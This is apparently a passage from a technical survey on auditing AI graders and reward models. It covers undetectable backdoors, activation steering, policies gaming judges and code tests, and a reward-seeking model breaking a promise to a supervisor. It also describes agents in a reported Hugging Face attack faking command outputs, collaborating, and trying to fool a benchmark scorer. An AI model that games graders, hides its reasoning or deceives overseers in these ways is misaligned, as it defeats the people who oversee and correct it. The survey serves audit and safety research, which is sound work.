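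Every search so far relies on a fault leaving some trace, but someone who trains a grader dishonestly can plant a fault that leaves none. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for classifiers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). These classifiers sort inputs into two classes, much as a grader accepts or rejects answers. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it.

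The proof for black-box auditors covers any model. The trainer adds a step that changes the output if one part of the input is a valid digital signature of the rest. Only the holder of the key can produce valid signatures. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the doctored model and the original differ. This holds even if the auditor has the weights, so a gradient search would fail too. But the proof does not rule out that an auditor who reads the weights might recognize the signature check itself.

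The guarantee against white-box auditors is stronger but covers a much narrower range of models, those with one hidden layer of random weights where training adjusts only the output layer. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even given the weights, the data and those random numbers, no efficient algorithm can tell whether the network has a backdoor. One version of this result assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, as much of post-quantum cryptography does. Another assumes that it is hard to find a hidden cluster in a random graph (the planted clique problem). The key holder adds the same key to every input, so anyone who sees an input with and without the key can copy it by subtracting one from the other.

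*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks processed with indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method of scrambling a program while preserving what it does. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) object that this is far from practical and that models without a backdoor must be obfuscated too. They also point out that, with the lattice-based backdoor of 2022, someone without the key can find inputs that work better than the key holder's.

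Their own construction works for deep networks, and even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell a doctored network from a clean one. It requires that the first layer be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, that the later layers roughly preserve distances, and that the inputs be whole numbers within a limited range. The backdoor also works differently, by changing any input into a different one with almost the same output. In a grader, that might let a bad answer get almost the same score as a good one. Language models do not normally have such a first layer, so the result does not cover typical reward models or judges.

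The proofs limit what an auditor can conclude from a clean result when the developer might be dishonest. They matter less for accidental faults. A policy in training is also an efficient search without the key, so it could not find the signature backdoor either. The danger would come from a key holder who secretly added signed answers to the training run.

Some defenses do not depend on detection. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verifying the training process, including the source of its random numbers, because a trainer who controls those numbers can plant a backdoor while doing everything else correctly. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) describe another approach, which they compare to handwashing because it removes germs without anyone having to see them. For example, suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong results for a secret 15% of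 inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. Because u is random, whoever planted the errors can't aim them at this sum, and a majority vote over many choices of u makes a mistake very unlikely.

The method needs only queries, but it relies on the known structure of addition. The 2024 proofs cover tasks whose true answers lie close to certain simple functions, such as linear functions or polynomials. Nobody has shown that the quality of a written answer has any such structure. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) also proves that, when the backdoor's trigger is random, efficient defense is impossible for function classes rich enough to support obfuscation.

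## What interventions prove about cause

Suppose the toy grader detects citations but gives them a weight of 0, as before, and that 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones cite a source. If half the answers are correct, and none contains flattery or the rare phrase, answers with a citation average 1.6 points and answers without one average 0.4. The citation signal is correlated with the score but doesn't contribute to it, and collecting more answers would only confirm the correlation. If an auditor sets the citation signal to zero and lets the grader finish its computation, no score changes. Setting the correctness signal to zero lowers the score of every correct answer from 2 to 0.

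A matched pair is also an intervention, but it changes the text, so it can't show which of the internal signals that respond to the edit changed the score. An auditor has to alter the activations to find that out. Editing or retraining the grader is a more extensive intervention, and training a policy against it shows what the grader's faults lead to.

### Altering activations

Auditors can alter activations by patching. In Nadaf's library, the auditor runs a reward model on a preferred and a rejected answer, copies one component's activations from one run into the other, runs the remaining layers, and records the change in score. Copying from the rejected answer into the preferred one tests whether the high score depends on that component. Copying the other way tests whether the component is enough to raise a low score. Auditors need both tests because if a grader has two flattery detectors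 and uses whichever is stronger, disabling either one changes nothing.

Steering adds a chosen direction v to the activations, with strength α:

h′ = h + αv

Adding αv to the last layer's activations changes a reward model's score by exactly α(W · v), which an auditor could calculate from the readout W without running the model. At earlier layers the auditor has to run the model to measure the effect, because the remaining layers may amplify the change or cancel its effect.

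Nadaf steered a public reward model along six concept directions. Moving one unit along "agreement" raised the score by 1.0. "Confidence" and "hedging" are near-opposites, yet they raised it by 0.77 and 0.71, so the directions probably share something broader than the concepts they are named after. Each of the six effects was close to 2.9 times that direction's alignment with W, so steering revealed little that the weights didn't already show.

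### A steering audit from start to finish

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, developed steering into a full audit procedure. They audited language models that make decisions about people, not graders, though a judge is the same kind of model giving a different kind of verdict. They made a gender vector as follows:

1. Collect sentences with varying amounts of gendered language.
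2. Measure how strongly the model associates each sentence with women or men, using the model's own output probabilities.
3. Subtract the average activation for neutral sentences, then average the activations on each side, giving more weight to stronger associations. The difference between the two averages is the vector v.
4. Use separate sentences to choose a layer and to scale v, so that strengths from −1 to 1 cover the model's range of associations.

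For race, they used texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. During the audit itself, they removed explicit mentions of gender from the prompt and changed the activation h to

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv

where v̂ is v scaled to length 1, and ρ is how far h already lies along it, measured from the neutral average. Subtracting ρv̂ removes the prompt's existing gender signal along v, so every case starts from the same neutral point. They then varied λ from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The slope of the model's output against λ is its sensitivity to gender.

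The four tasks were judging defendants from a sample of their speech, rating the credit risk of 1,000 loan applicants, admitting students to university, and answering medical exam questions. Steering and ordinary input-output tests both found gaps of under one percentage point for most models on admissions and medicine, so steering does not find bias everywhere. The results for credit scoring were different, and the table shows how much more often each model predicted bad credit for women than for men, in percentage points.

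| Model | Gender stated in the profile | Strongly gendered first names | Steering, first vector | Steering, second vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.7 | −4.3 | −5.1 | −4.8 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.2 | −2.9 | −2.4 | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | +1.1 | −1.8 | −3.7 | −2.2 |

Stating an applicant's gender moved Llama's predictions by less than a point, while steering moved them by about five. (The comparison is approximate, because the steering figures are slopes per unit of λ and the whole scale is two units long.)

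To check whether steering had found a real bias, Cyberey and colleagues inserted first names from US birth records into the profiles (the names column). Names that almost always belong to one sex produced a gap close to the steering estimate for Llama, and reversed the apparent direction of bias for Fin-Llama3, a finance model. This supports the steering result, but it also means that an auditor with only output access could have found the bias. Steering gave a reason to keep looking after the obvious test had found almost no bias.

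The results on race are less secure. For Saul-7B, a legal model, changing the defendant's dialect moved the conviction rate by about 3 points, while steering with a race vector moved it by about 20. A second race vector, made from different texts and applied at a different layer, moved it by less than 5. When the prompt stated the speaker's race, the model convicted Black speakers about 15 points less often. Both vectors moved the rate in the same direction, but the names check covered only gender and credit, so no comparable check confirms the 20-point effect.

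Another check was whether steering disturbed anything besides gender. Sobol' indices measure the share of variation in a model's output that comes from a single input, such as credit history. Steering changed the indices of the five most important inputs by at most 0.01, while adding names changed them by up to 0.07.

The method assumes that a concept lies along one direction, and it doesn't show which phrases in the input activate that concept. A standard reward model has no token probabilities for step 2, so the auditor would have to supply labels instead.

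### Steering a judge away from its own answers

*Breaking the Mirror* steered Llama-3.1-8B while it judged its own news summaries against GPT-3.5's. Three other models voted on which summary was better. When the judge chose its own summary, the choice counted as deserved if the majority agreed and biased if it didn't. The table covers tests in which the judge wasn't told who wrote each summary, and it also includes a judge fine-tuned to correct the bias.

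| Intervention | Biased votes reversed | Deserved votes reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Vector from the difference in average activations | 97% | 87% |
| Vector found by gradient descent | 97% | 47% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% |

The first vector reversed deserved votes almost as readily as biased ones, so its ability to change a verdict doesn't prove that it represents self-preference. The second is more selective, but it also reversed half of the votes in which the judge had correctly chosen GPT-3.5's summary. An auditor should therefore always report how steering affects verdicts that were already correct.

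### States the grader never reaches

A common objection is that interventions put a model into states that no real input produces, so its response may reveal little about how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that three common intervention methods all produced activations outside the natural range in real models. For example, suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and therefore outside the circle.

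Some of these departures are harmless because later layers ignore them. Others can activate normally inactive pathways, and may produce the expected behavior for a different reason than the researcher thinks. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a training penalty that keeps altered activations close to natural ones, but they present this only as a first step. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) instead moves activations along the curved surface where natural ones lie, rather than in a straight line.

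The size of a steering vector is a useful warning sign. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered one language model to put verbs into the past tense and another to translate English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as large as the difference that the task itself typically makes to the model's activations. At that natural size, the vectors did almost nothing. The team had picked settings where steering worked well, so badly chosen vectors don't explain the failure.

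They also found an intervention that passes a much stricter test. They trained a model to write down the state of a puzzle after every move, then altered its internal representation of one state without changing the text. In two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. The result also changed when the next move did. The later computation evidently used the altered value as a state of the puzzle.

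A matched pair of responses, identical except for a compliment, can help test whether a grader's flattery signal explains its preference for compliments. Suppose adding the compliment raises the score by 0.8. If a natural-sized change to the signal raises the score by the same amount, the signal probably explains the preference. If the signal needs 50 times its natural strength to have that effect, the auditor has found a way to raise the score but still doesn't know why compliments raise it.

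### Editing or retraining the grader

An auditor with the weights can change the grader permanently. For a reward model, the simplest edit removes one direction from the readout:

W′ = W − (W · v̂)v̂

Changes along v at the last layer then no longer affect the score. In the toy grader, this means setting the flattery weight to 0. The four wrong answers from the earlier GRPO example would then all score 0, so the policy would no longer learn to flatter from them. In a real reward model, other signals that correlate with flattery may still raise the score. Nadaf proposes testing whether such an edit affects a trained policy but has not run the experiment.

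There is evidence on retraining. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a policy to find exploits in a frozen reward model while evading a classifier that read the reward model's activations. They then retrained the reward model on the exploits and trained fresh policies against it. These are the results for policies built on Llama-3.1-8B:

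| Behavior of the policy | Before training on rewards | Original reward model | Original, with a penalty for drifting | Retrained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 43.1% |
| Answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 261 | 184 |
| Gaming code tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 32.3% |

Training usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, so the last two columns are the safer comparison. In those columns, the effect of retraining is about 11 points for both sycophancy and code gaming. This is good evidence that the original reward model partly caused both behaviors. But retraining changes many things in a reward model at once, so it doesn't show which feature caused them.

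### Training a trial policy

The most direct way to find out what a policy learns from a grader is to train a small policy against it. This intervention requires enough queries to the grader but no access to its internals. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, with a judge's verdicts as its only reward. Each run had 300 steps of 256 answers, or 76,800 verdicts.

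They tracked 14 tricks, such as answering with a lone "{" or a bare "Thought process:", and predicted which one the policy would exploit first. For each trick they calculated its exposure:

exposure = N × p × FPR

where N is the number of answers per step, p is how often the starting policy uses the trick, and FPR is how often the judge accepts it. Suppose a policy uses one trick in 2% of answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, while a second trick has rates of 1% and 90%. With 256 answers per step, the first earns about 3.1 rewards per step and the second 2.3, so the first should take hold sooner even though the judge is better at catching it.

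In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the first trick to take hold had the highest exposure, but it had the highest false positive rate in only six. Accuracy was also a poor predictor of which judge would be exploited. Of two related judges, the policy exploited the more accurate one in all three runs on hard problems and the less accurate one in only one. All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, where an accepted trick is often the only rewarded answer in its group and gets about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on easy problems.

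In several runs, the policy later replaced its first trick with one that the judge accepted more often. When Lyu and colleagues added a rule rejecting one trick, the policy found another in all four runs. An auditor should therefore keep looking after finding the first exploit.

A trial run with no exploitation is only weak evidence that the grader is sound. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original policy contained any of the tricks, and runs that started from policies without planted tricks showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The researchers had to plant the tricks by first fine-tuning the policy on examples. A developer's policy may have different habits and will usually train for much longer, so an auditor should start the trial from that policy where possible.

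If the developer limits queries, the auditor can estimate exposure without training anything. Testing 14 tricks on the study's 471 audit problems takes 6,594 verdicts, less than a tenth as many as a full run. Measuring p took another 4,000 samples, but these come from the policy and require no grader queries. But this method covers only tricks already on the list, whereas a trained policy can find new ones.

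### What a policy believes about its grader

An auditor can also intervene by changing what the policy believes about its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using four checkpoints (saved versions) from one OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. They tested whether the model did what it thought the grader rewarded, even when it thought its users or developers wanted something else.

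They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The two parties' preferences must conflict because a model told only about the grader's preference might infer that its developers share it, and follow it for their sake. They then measured the difference in behavior between the two copies.

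In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to complete a coding task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers also used harmless coding preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints more often followed the grader's preference when it conflicted with those of users, leadership or a fictional EU law. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. Behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents.

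As a further check, Højmark and colleagues tested an open model that another group had trained to cheat on unit tests. It shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second model, cheating raised the shift only from 2 points to 15. They also cite a test by Anthropic in which steering against Claude Fable 5's internal representation of its grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward.

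The o3 result is causal evidence about the policy, because what the late checkpoint believed about the grader determined whether it usually kept its promise. However, the result comes from a single training run, and fine-tuning on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs.

The experiment provides almost no evidence about the grader that trained o3. The grader preferences in its documents were invented, and it never measured what the real grader rewarded. A policy could learn to follow its grader's preferences even if the grader made no mistakes, because doing the task properly and satisfying those preferences would earn the same reward. A policy also doesn't need any concept of a grader to exploit a faulty one, since reinforcement alone can make the phrase "Thought process:" more common.

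An auditor would therefore need to test the two separately. The belief test requires permission to fine-tune the policy's checkpoints but no access to the grader, while trial training requires the grader's scores. But the results need to be interpreted together. Lyu and colleagues' policy had to produce a trick by chance before the judge could reward it. A policy that seeks reward and learns of a fault in its grader could try the exploit deliberately, so even a fault with almost no exposure at the start of training might not stay rare.

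## Questions that need training records

Even an auditor with all five tiers of access, including the grader's weights and permission to retrain it, would not know some facts about how the developer used the grader. The auditor may have the version that scored the policy, or one that the developer repaired later. The developer may have given the grader only the policy's answers, or also the reasoning before them. The grader's weights don't show how much its score counted toward the final reward, which accepted answers were wrong, or what the developer did when someone noticed a problem. To find out, the auditor needs code, logs, saved answers and records of decisions.

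The way a developer combines scores can matter as much as a fault in one of them. Suppose the toy grader scores the same four wrong answers, two plain and two flattering, but now supplies only a tenth of the reward. A second grader, which gives 0 or 1 for clear formatting, supplies the rest. If all four answers get the same formatting mark, flattery adds just 0.08 to the reward, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are still +1 and −1. If one plain and one flattering answer are well formatted and the others aren't, flattery raises an answer's advantage by only 0.18, compared with 2 before. Because the grader has the same fault in both cases, an auditor who wants to know how much it affected training needs the reward formula and every grader's score for each saved answer.

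### Graders that read the policy's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers monitor this text for signs of misbehavior and generally try to keep it away from graders, because a model that loses reward when its reasoning reveals misbehavior may learn to leave out the evidence and keep misbehaving.

In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed chains of thought to reward code in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes, and in some cases to preference models (a kind of reward model). The error affected tasks using a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It had also affected the training of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much this changed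 Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks the error plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

This error was in the code that passed text to the reward models, so no test of the models themselves would have exposed it. An auditor could have found it by reading that code or a sample of the logged inputs.

According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI found a similar fault when it built a system to detect training on chains of thought and scanned its past runs. Some judges had received the reasoning of recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected judge scored 1.5% of the attempts.

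OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably did little harm. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the judges' scores, and a measure of how well the models' reasoning could be monitored stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, mostly agreed, but noted that both measurements could miss a rare effect. The policy might mention a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the judge might lower its score only in those. That would be 1.5 in 100,000 attempts, too few for either measurement to detect. Whether they could still teach the policy to hide the goal depends on the total number of attempts in the run, and OpenAI did not publish the scale of its training because that is commercially sensitive.

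OpenAI ran experiments on how much pressure it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one used more affected samples than any of the released models had, and the amounts tested did not change the properties OpenAI examined. Redwood Research found this convincing for those properties, but not for rare admissions of bad intentions, which might respond differently. As a more informative measurement, it suggested the average difference between scores given with and without the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of rewards in training. An auditor could compute this from the old judge and a sample of saved attempts, but would still need to know the size of the run to interpret it.

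An auditor may also ask how the developer responded to errors. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that another error had already exposed chains of thought late in Opus 4.6's training, in far fewer episodes. It argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after noticing that error. To assess this criticism, an auditor would need to know when Anthropic noticed the smaller error, what staff changed in response, and why their checks missed the larger one.

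### A repaired grader and a lasting habit

The "goblin" case shows why dates matter. OpenAI first used records of production traffic to trace the problem to the Nerdy personality, and from there to the faulty reward signal. A search of the fine-tuning data for a later model, GPT-5.5, turned up many more examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics too, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

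The fine-tuning data suggests how a grader's fault can keep affecting a model after the grader is no longer used. The reward makes a word more common in the policy's answers. The developer then uses some of those answers as further training examples, which makes the model even more likely to produce the word.

In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the faulty reward signal from training, and filtered out data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. An auditor who received only the repaired graders would have found no bias toward goblins, and so no explanation for GPT-5.5's use of the words. OpenAI also added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the words. An auditor who tested only the finished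 product might mistake the effect of that instruction for a repair of the model.

### Which rewarded answers were wrong

Moya and colleagues proved that training logs alone can't identify wrongly accepted answers, so someone has to recheck answers with a more reliable test, which usually costs too much to run on all of them. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how a developer should spend a limited number of rechecks while a policy is still training.

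Their method follows from how GRPO calculates advantages. If the grader accepts k of the K answers in a group, and gives the rest the same failing reward, each accepted answer has an advantage of

A = √((K − 1)(K − k) / (K · k))

(The standard deviation here uses K − 1 in its denominator.) In a group of 16, a single accepted answer gets an advantage of 3.75, while each of twelve accepted answers gets 0.56. If both are equally likely to be wrong, rechecking the single answer removes almost seven times as much encouragement of the exploit. The procedure is:

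1. Sort the groups by their number of accepted answers, fewest first, leaving out groups with none.
2. Recheck every accepted answer in each group, in that order, until a fixed share of all accepted answers has used up the budget.
3. Replace the reward of each wrong answer with 2b − a, where a is the reward for passing and b the reward for failing.

In the main experiment, a was 3.5 and b was 0.5, so a wrong answer that had passed received −2.5. In a group with four such answers and twelve ordinary failures, the advantages before the recheck are +1.68 for the four and −0.56 for the twelve. Lowering the four rewards to 0.5 would make all the rewards equal, and the policy would learn nothing from the group. Lowering them to −2.5 changes the advantages to −1.68 and +0.56, so training discourages the exploit as strongly as it would have reinforced it without the recheck.

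The experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems. The model could cheat by writing its own test function, which the grader would run. The real tests were the stronger verifier. At the start, about 24% of answers were exploits, and each run lasted 40 steps.

| Accepted answers rechecked (up to a third) | Exploits in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Single answers at random | 46–56% |
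| Whole groups at random | 36–52% |
| Whole groups, fewest accepted answers first | close to 0% |

The last method also used about half as many rechecks as the random ones, because the number of accepted answers fell as the exploit disappeared. But it needed a large enough budget. When the developer could recheck only a tenth of accepted answers, exploits still made up 40% and 45% of answers at the end of two runs. The method also needed the penalty. In a variant that rechecked eight groups per step, giving wrong answers the ordinary failing reward instead of the penalty left exploits at 46%.

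Li and colleagues predicted whether exploitation would persist or die out in a run, using about 1,000 prompts from its start. They applied the planned rechecks to these prompts and added up the advantages of the wrong answers. The sign of the total gave the correct prediction in 33 of 39 runs.

An outside auditor could make the same rechecks after training, using saved answers, rewards and group memberships. This would identify the wrong answers that influenced the policy most, without access to the grader's internals. Changing the rewards, however, requires the developer's cooperation during the run.

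This method gives a biased estimate of how many accepted answers were wrong. Early in training, 55% to 63% of its rechecks caught an exploit, compared with 44% to 46% for groups chosen at random. Reweighting the results can't correct the bias, because groups with many accepted answers may have no chance of selection. A random sample of accepted answers avoids this problem. If 100 of 400 sampled answers are wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate is about 21% to 29%.

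The experiments covered two small models on two tasks and began after exploitation had become common. They relied on verifiers that were dependable and inexpensive to run. An auditor's verifier that has the same blind spot as the grader will not find the grader's errors, and a developer that trains on the verifier's verdicts may push the policy toward those errors.

Automatic monitoring of training logs is an easier alternative, but it can miss this kind of fault. Anthropic tested a key part of its monitoring on realistic examples of reward hacking, and that part detected about 90% of them. In one example that it did not reliably detect, a model stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepted it.

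### Training-run assessments

Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, proposed in 2026 that outside evaluators routinely examine training runs, and it intends to do so itself. Its main concern is scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own goals and hides them from its developer. Apollo puts the probability at somewhat more than 50% that a model would reveal scheming at some point in training, before it had learned to conceal it well, so tests of the final version might come too late. The training records Apollo asks for would also help an auditor trace ordinary grader faults.

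As part of an assessment, the evaluator can send the developer a fixed set of tests to run on the policy's checkpoints, or query the checkpoints directly and follow up on anything odd. These tests can show when a habit appeared, but not whether the developer's graders rewarded it.

To find out why a policy's behavior changed during training, the evaluator inspects the fine-tuning examples, training environments, reward models, and the policy's attempts with their scores. Suppose a policy begins to flatter users between two checkpoints. The developer can repair a single broken reward model, but the repair is much harder if hundreds of environments each rewarded flattery slightly. To interpret the attempts, the evaluator also needs details such as the group size and whether the developer discarded bad attempts or gave them low rewards.

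The remaining part is a process review, which needs the developer's records of what it noticed during training and how it responded. It may have repaired a grader and restarted from an earlier checkpoint, or left the grader unchanged and added data to counteract the model's bad behavior. Anthropic, for example, says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misbehavior. A process review could establish which environments it fixed or removed, when, and why.

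If a developer repeatedly finds alarming reasoning and responds by training on examples of nicer-looking reasoning, it may teach the policy to hide the alarming kind. This could happen even if each repair is sensible and no grader ever sees a chain of thought. Nobody has established how much of this training is acceptable. Anthropic says it does not train directly against its monitors or alignment audits. It says that when it finds a problem, it builds a separate test for developing the repair and takes the corrective training data from another source. An outsider would need the decision log to check whether Anthropic followed this practice.

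Developers may not want outsiders to read their training data. Under one option in Apollo Research's proposal, the evaluator writes grading prompts, and the developer uses them to scan the data with a language model and shares only the scores. For instance, the evaluator could ask the model whether an attempt shows signs of gaming the grader.

Each such prompt creates another judge that makes its own errors. If 100 of ten million attempts contain an exploit, and the prompt wrongly flags 1% of the others, the evaluator gets about 100,000 false alarms and at most 100 real cases. Scores alone don't separate them, so the developer could also return a few raw examples, such as those with the highest scores or those on which two scoring models disagree most. The evaluator must also trust that the developer scanned all the data, unless the developer can prove what it ran. For a first trial, the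 two sides could use an old training run, or only the data between two neighboring checkpoints that behave differently.

### Investigations after an incident

On July 28, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published questions for outside investigators to answer after AI agents seriously misbehave. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, some are about the incident itself: which models took part, under what conditions and safeguards, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done worse in other circumstances. Others are about its causes: whether particular reinforcement-learning runs reinforced the behavior, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove those causes.

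To answer these questions, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and use classifiers to search the training data for similar behavior. It also recommends experiments that remove part of the training data to see how the behavior changes. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

The next day, OpenAI agreed to the much narrower investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which two METR employees and one from Redwood Research carried out over six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the seven agreed questions, in substance:

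1. Which models took part, and how was OpenAI using them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did different instances of the models collaborate?
7. Did the benchmark they were attempting contribute to the behavior?

OpenAI requested the last one. The investigation's scope excluded how the behavior arose in training and whether it was part of a broader pattern. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's own 37-page report also covers events before and after the attack. The investigators did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

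One finding is that the agents were wrong about the benchmark's scorer, which they were trying to fool. They believed it would read their transcripts and reject solutions obtained by the wrong method, but OpenAI had not implemented that check. The investigators could see this belief in the transcripts, but they needed information about OpenAI's setup to learn that it was false. The scorer was used for evaluation, not training, but what a policy writes about a training grader could mislead an auditor in the same way.

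Agents often acted on requests from other agents. A researcher noted that their training had included collaboration in certain cases, which might explain this. The investigators could not follow up on this lead either, because the agreement did not give them access to training records.

The investigators also had to check whether their records were complete. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript in which each was written. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, although many transcripts had small parts missing.

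Agents had also faked the output of at least one command in about 7% of the transcripts. The fakes METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The investigators also had too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The model made errors and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

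An auditor of a grader could run a similar check on training logs by picking rewards at random and tracing each to the saved answer, the exact text the grader received, and the grader version that scored it. The logs are more trustworthy if the developer kept them somewhere the policy could not edit.

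## Experiments comparing auditors with different access

Most studies test an auditing method on its own, which makes it hard to tell how much the auditor's access helped. A few experiments compare auditors with different access to the same target. The targets are small classifiers and language models, not production graders, and in most cases researchers planted a fault so they would know what the auditors should find.

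### How to measure what access is worth

Goyal and colleagues varied three resources together: how far into a model the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor had, and how much computing power. The auditor in these experiments is a probe, here a small neural network, whose number of parameters stands for computing power. Slightly condensed, the method is:

1. Choose a property ψ to measure, such as the size of a bias, and a way to score the auditor's estimates.
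2. Choose several amounts of each resource. One combination is r = (ℓ, n, p), where ℓ is the level of access, n the number of queries and p the number of parameters in the probe.
3. For each combination, train a probe h on cases where ψ is known. The probe receives only S, the information that r allows, and returns an estimate h(S).
4. Test the probe on new cases, repeat with other probe designs, and keep the best result, P(r).
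5. Draw curves through the combinations that have the same P(r), like contour lines on a map.

If one curve passes through both "scores and 1,000 queries" and "activations and 100 queries", a developer that refuses to share activations could offer ten times as many queries instead. If P(r) doesn't change as access increases, deeper access doesn't improve the audit.

P(r) reflects only the probes that were tried, and a better method might get more from the same resources. The contour charts also show the best of 64 runs, chosen by its result on the test data, which makes every combination look slightly better than an auditor could expect. Drawing the curves requires full access to the targets and the right answer for every case. An auditor won't have that for a developer's grader, but could draw the curves for open reward models before negotiating.

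### Gaps between groups

The first of their three tasks was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups:

Δ = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

The team trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of many sizes and gave each auditor between 4 and 100 queries. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error in Δ by 0.04 to 0.10. Using a larger probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to the logit and all the hidden layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

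Sampling error explains much of this. If an auditor subtracts one group's acceptance rate from the other's, the standard error of the difference is up to 0.10 with 50 queries per group and up to 0.01 with 5,000. This result should carry over to AI graders, since the same reasoning applies to the difference between a grader's average scores for, say, flattering and plain answers. A developer that offers activations but caps queries would be giving the auditor the less useful resource for this question.

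### Substituted responses

In the second task, the developer may cheat by sometimes returning the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor submitted. If the model is a grader, the developer could return its verdict on a plain answer when the auditor had submitted a flattering one.

Goyal and colleagues made the substitution hard to notice. The substitute had the opposite verdict from the real input, a logit about equally far from the threshold, and otherwise the closest possible match. Across 1,500 small classifiers, auditors who saw only verdicts had an AUROC of about 0.50, which is chance, however many queries they made and however large their probe was. Averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, deeper access helped as follows:

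| Added access | Gain in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logit | 0.08 |
| Hidden layer closest to the output | 0.06 |
| Middle hidden layer | almost none |
| Hidden layer closest to the input | 0.05 |

The layer closest to the input probably helps because it retains details that later layers discard. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, but only for auditors who could see more than the verdict. These averages include auditors with a single query per classifier, who stayed near chance at every level of access.

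The access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In a variant of the experiment, the developer simply substituted the most similar input with the opposite verdict. Such inputs tend to lie close to the threshold, so their logits are near zero, and an auditor who saw only the logits could detect the cheating almost perfectly.

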